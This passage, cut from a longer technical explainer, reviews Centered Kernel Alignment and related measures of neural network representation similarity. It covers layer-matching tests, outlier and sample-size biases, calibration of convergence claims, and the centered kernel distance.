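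According to the paper's abstract, CKA, unlike CCA, "can reliably identify correspondences" between networks with different random starts. This contrast holds for the convolutional networks but not for these Transformers, where CCA also works, often better than linear CKA. The Transformer test should be easier for CCA because all the sublayers have the same width, so none has an advantage from its size, and because Transformers of that period typically had 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer, far fewer than the number of tokens. CCA's failure on Tiny-10 therefore seems at least partly due to wide, unequal layers and too few examples.

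The claim that linear and RBF kernels give similar results also needs qualifying, because RBF CKA at 0.4 is 24.5 points more accurate than linear CKA after the residual connection. A plausible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that residual connections carry the same large directions through many sublayers. Linear CKA gives those directions most of the weight, so neighbouring sublayers look almost the same. Linear regression, which also weights directions by variance, has its worst result at the same point.

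After the scaling step, CKA scores form a checkerboard across all ten models, with self-attention sublayers resembling other self-attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers resembling other feed-forward sublayers. CCA can't detect this pattern because, unlike CKA, it is unaffected by such rescaling, which is also why its accuracies in the first two columns are identical.

### Later repetitions

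Other researchers have since repeated the test. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, used Tiny-10 again, with eight layers and 1,024 images. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections, and ViT-Ti, a small Transformer for images. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, used five copies each of two sizes of the language model GPT-2. Two of these papers also tried the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two representations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

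| Networks | Source | Linear CKA (%) | Procrustes (%) | CCA-based index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-10 | Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani | 94.4 | 66.0 | 12.5 (mean squared CCA) |
| ResNet-18 | Balogh and Jelasity | 96.1 | 19.2 | 12.5 (PWCCA) |
| ViT-Ti | Balogh and Jelasity | 34.8 | 18.3 | 8.3 (PWCCA) |
| GPT-2 small | Leask and colleagues | 69 | not tested | 50 (SVCCA) |
| GPT-2 medium | Leask and colleagues | 61 | not tested | 44 (SVCCA) |

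Linear CKA has the highest accuracy in every row, but it comes close to the 2019 figure only on the convolutional networks. On ViT-Ti it finds about a third of the matches. Two newer methods, which describe each activation by its relation to a set of reference activations, do better on GPT-2, with accuracies of 78% to 89%.

The CCA results of 12.5% and 8.3% are one in eight and one in twelve, the accuracy an index gets if it matches every layer to the same one. For Tiny-10, the theorem about wide layers probably explains this. All eight convolutional layers have more than 1,024 neurons, so with 1,024 images CCA must give every pair the same score. The large difference between the two Procrustes results on convolutional networks may come from scale. Balogh and Jelasity's formula doesn't first put the two layers on a common scale, so it could have the same problem as HSIC.

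Even on ResNet-18, CKA sometimes fails to match corresponding layers. It matched every layer correctly in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), which averaged scores over five networks, but missed layer five in *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), which compared a single pair of networks.

### What does a correct match establish?

The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, point out that such a test is only as valid as the assumption that representations fall into the expected groups. They consider it an advantage that the test doesn't require understanding what a particular score means.

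The assumption is reasonable for Tiny-10, whose layers change in resolution and number of filters and have fairly distinct jobs. It is weaker for a Transformer, because residual connections make each sublayer's output a modified copy of its input. If sublayers 6 and 7 are nearly the same, an index that matches one to the other may be describing the network accurately, but the test counts this as an error, the same as matching sublayer 1 to sublayer 12. CKA's 34.8% accuracy on ViT-Ti could therefore reflect a weakness in CKA or a real lack of distinct layers, and the accuracy alone can't show which.

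Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give a reason to expect corresponding layers to match: networks that differ only in their random start make highly correlated predictions on familiar kinds of data. They compared five pairs of BERT language models and found that PWCCA put the two seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA placed a seventh layer closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 in its own network. But they also found that the random start sometimes affects how much information a layer provides for a task. A test based on matching corresponding layers would wrongly penalize an index that detected such a difference.

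Some evidence goes against the idea that layers correspond one-to-one. *Model Stitching* (2023) joined the front part of one small ResNet to the back part of another with a trained connecting layer, then measured the combined network's accuracy. Each layer connected well to every layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in the other network, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that each would have one good partner. This is weak evidence that those layers are alike, though, because Balogh and Jelasity found that such connecting layers can reach high accuracy by producing activations unlike any the second network normally receives. When they used stitching to compare the layers of a single ResNet-18, it identified a layer as most similar to itself only 64% of the time.

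Layer-matching accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every CKA value would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 without changing any matches. An index that gave the right layer 0.99 and every wrong layer 0.98 would get 100%. So an accuracy of 99.3% supports using CKA to find which of several layers is closest, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means two layers are very similar, or that 0.9 in one pair of networks is comparable to 0.9 in another. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani measured the gap between the correct match and the best wrong one. Their index compares how layers respond to small changes in the image. Its best version was less accurate than linear CKA (93.8% against 94.4%) but had a larger gap.

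### Depth and architecture

Kornblith and colleagues then used linear CKA to study how a network's design affects its representations. They started with a ten-layer convolutional network that had 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy to 95.0%, but the four- and eightfold versions reached only 93.2% and 91.9%. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, as measured by CKA, which suggested that those layers were adding little.

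The researchers checked this without CKA by training a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer. In the shallower networks, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily with depth. In the deepest one, it stopped rising less than halfway through, so the later layers did not make the image classes easier to separate linearly, though they could still have changed the representation in other ways. Because the classifier doesn't depend on any similarity index, this result is some of the paper's best evidence that a high CKA score can reflect a real property of a network.

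The CKA scores of a 62-layer ResNet formed a grid rather than a plateau. Activations taken just after a residual connection resembled one another, but those from inside the blocks between connections did not. Layers at the same image resolution were also more similar than layers at different resolutions.

CKA also matched layers at similar relative depths in networks of different depths, with and without residual connections, as if making a network deeper had inserted new layers between the old ones. Between Tiny-10 and a 14-layer ResNet, the paper reports a meaningful pattern only with CKA. Different architectures have no established layer pairs, so this judgement rests on how plausible the pattern looks, and the paper gives no accuracy for it.

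### Width, training data and shared directions

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also tested the effect of width, using ten networks at each of several widths from 4 to 4,096 filters per layer. As width increased, networks with different random starts had more similar representations, and CKA approached 1. Early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest networks.

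The 2019 experiments also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs instead of ten. The early layers were similar across the two training datasets, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, but the later layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to trained ones, so the early-layer similarity is not just a product of the architecture. Networks with and without batch normalization were also similar, and differed most at the last convolutional layer.

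Kornblith and colleagues also calculated CKA separately for the images in each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The pattern across layers was similar to the one for all images. This suggests that CKA detects similarities in how the two networks arrange images within a class, and not only that both networks put images of the same class close together.

Their last experiment examined which directions two networks share. They took each principal component of one network, as a list of the examples' positions along it, and multiplied it by the other network's kernel matrix. If the networks share that component, the result points in nearly the same direction as the component and is stretched about as much as it would be by the first network's own kernel matrix. This was true for the largest components, but the networks shared far fewer directions than they had neurons. In the 64-neuron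 pooling layer, they shared about ten, roughly the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

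## When does a CKA score mislead, and what corrections exist?

Some CKA scores describe the geometry of two layers correctly but are a poor guide to how the networks behave. Others are bad estimates because the researcher used too few examples or recorded too few neurons.

### Deleting directions that a task needs

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, starting with the smallest, from the 768-neuron last layer of a BERT model. After each deletion, they measured how far the reduced layer was from the original and trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to judge the sentiment of sentences. They treated a difference as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between BERT models with different random starts. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

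| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the change, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happened because Equation 14 weights components by their variance. If a layer only loses some components, its CKA with the original layer is the square root of the ratio of Σλ² over the remaining components to Σλ² over all components. Suppose a layer has 10 components with a variance of 10 and 100 components with a variance of 1. Deleting all 100 small components removes half of the total variance, but the CKA is still 0.95.

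The orthogonal Procrustes distance is more sensitive. If both centered layers are scaled so that their squared entries sum to 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the same example, the nuclear norm is the square root of the share of variance that remains, or 0.71. This makes the squared distance 0.59 out of a possible 2, while 1 − CKA is 0.05 out of a possible 1.

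Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure tracked differences in accuracy across larger collections of BERT models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that larger distances always go with larger differences in accuracy.

| What varied between representations | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start (two classification tasks) | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.83 |
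| Deleted components and random start | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning, tested on unusual sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning (two hard tests) | 0.23, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.07 | 0.20, 0.03 |

CKA had the highest correlations when the representations came from different layers, which fits its success in the layer-matching test. It did worst when the representations differed in small components. Procrustes was never far behind the best measure in the first three rows, and no measure did well in the last row. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that two layers would support a task equally well, especially if the task depends on low-variance directions.

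### Moving points without mixing up the classes

CKA can also be low when a network could easily ignore the difference. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a centered representation X and a copy in which some of the examples have moved a distance c in one direction. Let S be the examples that stay in place and ρ their share of the total. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

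ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

The first factor is the ratio of unmoved to moved examples. The second is the squared length of the unmoved examples' average, divided by the average squared length of all examples in X. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which estimates how many dimensions the original representation effectively uses. It is 1 if one component carries all the variance, and equals the number of neurons if all components carry equal amounts.

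For a single outlier among 10,000 examples, the first factor is about 0.0001. If that example had a typical length before the shift and D is 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples have kept their positions relative to one another. But the limit is close to 1 if X consists of two tight clusters of equal size and the shift pushes them further apart, because the split between them was already the main structure in X.

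Davari and colleagues tested CKA on representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, taken from the last layer before the output of a small convolutional network. They moved one class at a time in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to almost 0, yet the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when it was moved much farther.

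Switching to a Gaussian (RBF) kernel doesn't reliably help. In a test with two 1,000-dimensional cubes of 10,000 points each, moving one cube quickly brought both linear and RBF CKA below 0.2. RBF CKA stayed unchanged only with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, which was the least accurate RBF setting in the layer-matching test.

The same researchers then changed a network's CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its layers. They trained the network further to keep its original outputs while producing a map of their choice. Before this training, the network's accuracy was 85.9%.

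| Target for the map | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Extra training produced CKA maps that resembled a Christmas tree and a sword, in networks with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7%. In the network with similar layers, the extra training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training goals did not specify this method.

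The experiment shows that networks with very different CKA maps can have nearly the same accuracy. Because these networks were explicitly trained to change their maps, it doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces misleading ones. Davari and colleagues write that it is "not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA", and that many applications may not encounter the problematic changes. They advise particular caution with models trained by unknown procedures, such as downloaded pretrained models, and recommend using several similarity measures.

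### Dominant images in large networks

Kornblith's later work found that ordinary training can also produce influential outliers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA maps for ResNets of many widths and depths. In the large networks, many consecutive layers had very similar representations, which appeared as a bright square on the map. They called this the block structure. It depended on a network's size relative to its training data, since smaller networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

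Within the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, so Equation 14 is approximately the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Removing that component before calculating CKA almost eliminated the block. Layers in the block were also unlike those in networks trained from different random initializations, whereas corresponding layers were reasonably similar across networks without a block.

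Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude above the median. Within each network, these dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with a different random start. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly, while plain white images had much less effect on them.

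The researchers recalculated CKA without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and removing the top 1% was enough in one of them. CKA with RBF and cosine kernels was also sensitive to these images, though linear CKA produced especially strong blocks.

The high scores were correct in that the layers did share a high-variance direction. But a reader of the map could conclude that the layers represented all images alike, although only a minority of images, which had similar backgrounds, had produced the high scores. The block also had little to do with how well the network performed. Adding a training penalty whenever the first principal component exceeded 20% of a layer's variance removed the block without reducing accuracy.

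Outliers can therefore raise the CKA score if two layers share them, or lower it if only one layer has them. Recalculating CKA without the examples that have the largest activations is a simple check for both problems.

### Turning CKA into a distance

Researchers who compare many networks often want to group them or plot them as points, which requires a consistent measure of distance. The obvious choice, 1 − CKA, violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points can't exceed the total distance through a third.

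For example, suppose three layers use the same two perpendicular directions, with variances of (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87). The second layer has a CKA of 0.87 with each of the others, which have a CKA of 0.5 with each other. If distance is measured as 1 − CKA, the first and third layers are 0.5 apart, but their distances to the second layer add up to only 0.27. Two layers can therefore both be close to a third and still be far from each other.

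*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, which Kornblith co-wrote, proves that angles obey the triangle inequality. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered kernel matrices, so its arccosine is a proper distance. In the example, the angles are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, and the two smaller ones add up to exactly the largest.

The paper counted violations for related scores but not for CKA itself. A score based on regularized CCA broke the rule for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. Switching from that score to its angular version also changed how a clustering method grouped the mouse brain regions. Taking the arccosine preserves the ranking of scores, so it doesn't affect layer matching or reduce the influence of outliers.

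### Too few examples raise the score

Two unrelated representations should have a CKA of 0. With a limited number of examples, they don't. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two layers with p neurons each and n examples, it simplifies to p/(p + n + 1). With 1,000 examples:

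| Neurons per layer | Expected CKA of unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |

The diagonals of the kernel matrices cause this. Each diagonal entry is an example's dot product with itself, which is positive and averages about p for p random neurons with a variance of 1. The other entries vary around zero, with a typical size of √p. CKA multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and sums the products. The off-diagonal products mostly cancel, while the diagonal ones all add to the total, so the diagonals increasingly determine the score as p grows.

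The approximation assumes independent neurons of equal variance. Activations in trained networks usually concentrate in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller than one would expect from the number of neurons.

Debiased CKA replaces each HSIC in the formula with an estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2012:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

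Here K̃ and L̃ are the uncentered kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of the entries of K̃. The second and third terms do the centering. The estimator needs at least four examples, and debiased CKA can be slightly negative for unrelated layers. Nguyen and colleagues used the same estimator to calculate CKA from batches of 256 images, which avoids storing a whole dataset's activations at once.

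According to Murphy and colleagues, Kornblith and his co-authors recommended the debiased version of CKA in an update to their paper, but researchers kept publishing results with the original version. The difference matters most for brain recordings, which tend to have many measurements and few examples. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic brain recordings (MEG) from people viewing the same pictures. They then shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Original CKA was only slightly higher for the correctly ordered fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and it was equally high for ordered and shuffled MEG data. Debiased CKA was about zero for all shuffled data. For correctly ordered data, it showed a small similarity with fMRI and none with MEG.

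### Too few neurons lower the score

Debiased CKA assumes that the researcher has recorded every relevant neuron, but electrodes in a brain reach only a small fraction of them. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that recording only some neurons makes debiased CKA too low on average. For two populations with the same participation ratio D and q recorded neurons each, they approximate the expected score as the true score divided by 1 + (D − 1)/q. If D is 300 and q is 200, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40.

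The bias comes from the denominator, which compares each population with itself and so includes products of a neuron with itself. These products are too large on average. The numerator has no such products because it compares neurons from two separate populations. Chun and colleagues corrected the denominator by leaving these products out. In simulations, their estimator came close to the true score even with few neurons, although a small bias remained.

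This problem matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can record the whole layer, but it returns if they sample neurons to save computation.

### Do large models converge?

Bias from limited examples has affected a prominent claim about AI models, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores, including CKA, increased with model size.

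*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two reasons why larger models would score higher even if their representations were not converging. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raises the score of unrelated representations. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

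The paper corrects for both by shuffling:

1. Calculate the similarity score for the correctly matched examples.
2. Shuffle the order of the examples in one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times; the paper's synthetic tests used 200 shuffles.
3. Find the threshold that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Set the calibrated score to 0 if the real score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, divide its excess over the threshold by the largest possible excess.

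With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a score of 1 stays at 1. If the study reports the maximum over all layer pairs, the maximum must also be computed for each shuffle, with the same new order applied to every layer.

The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

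By contrast, the correlation between capability and mutual k-nearest neighbours, a measure of local neighbourhoods, stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This measure takes the ten examples closest to each example in both models and counts how many appear in both lists. Its expected score for unrelated models is about 10/1,023, or 0.01, however wide the layers are. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the actual distances between nearby examples, showed no alignment. The models' lists of neighbours increasingly overlapped, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar.

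The paper describes its conclusion as refining the original hypothesis, because matching global geometry would imply matching neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. Its evidence weakens the case for global convergence without ruling it out. A calibrated score of zero means the similarity didn't clearly exceed chance with these 1,024 examples.

### An alternative that allows unbiased estimates

Shuffling gives the score a meaningful zero, but it doesn't make the estimate correct on average. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator. HSIC is an average over groups of examples and neurons, so a suitable sample average estimates it without bias. But CKA divides one HSIC by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Debiased CKA therefore reduces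 the bias without eliminating it. The squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator either.

The centered kernel distance (CKD) uses the same three quantities but avoids the division:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Xiong and colleagues built an unbiased estimator of CKD² by combining the corrections for limited examples and limited neurons. They also proved an upper bound on its variance, or how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. For m examples and layers with q₁ and q₂ sampled neurons, the bound is C(CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/m + 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ and C is a constant. This rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so complex inputs such as natural images don't require exponentially more examples.

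With 1,000 examples and 100 neurons from each system, the formula gives an ε of 0.021. Increasing the examples to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling the neurons lowers it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of examples and neurons roughly equal, unless one is much harder to collect.

CKD satisfies the triangle inequality but, unlike CKA, isn't invariant to isotropic scaling. For the two three-image layers from earlier, the totals were 394, 394 and 103, so the squared distance is 394 + 394 − 206 = 582, before dividing by the numbers of images and neurons. Multiplying the first layer's activations by 10 raises this to 3,919,794, although the images' arrangement stays the same. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is a better measure overall, and leave a comparable analysis of normalized measures such as CKA to future work.
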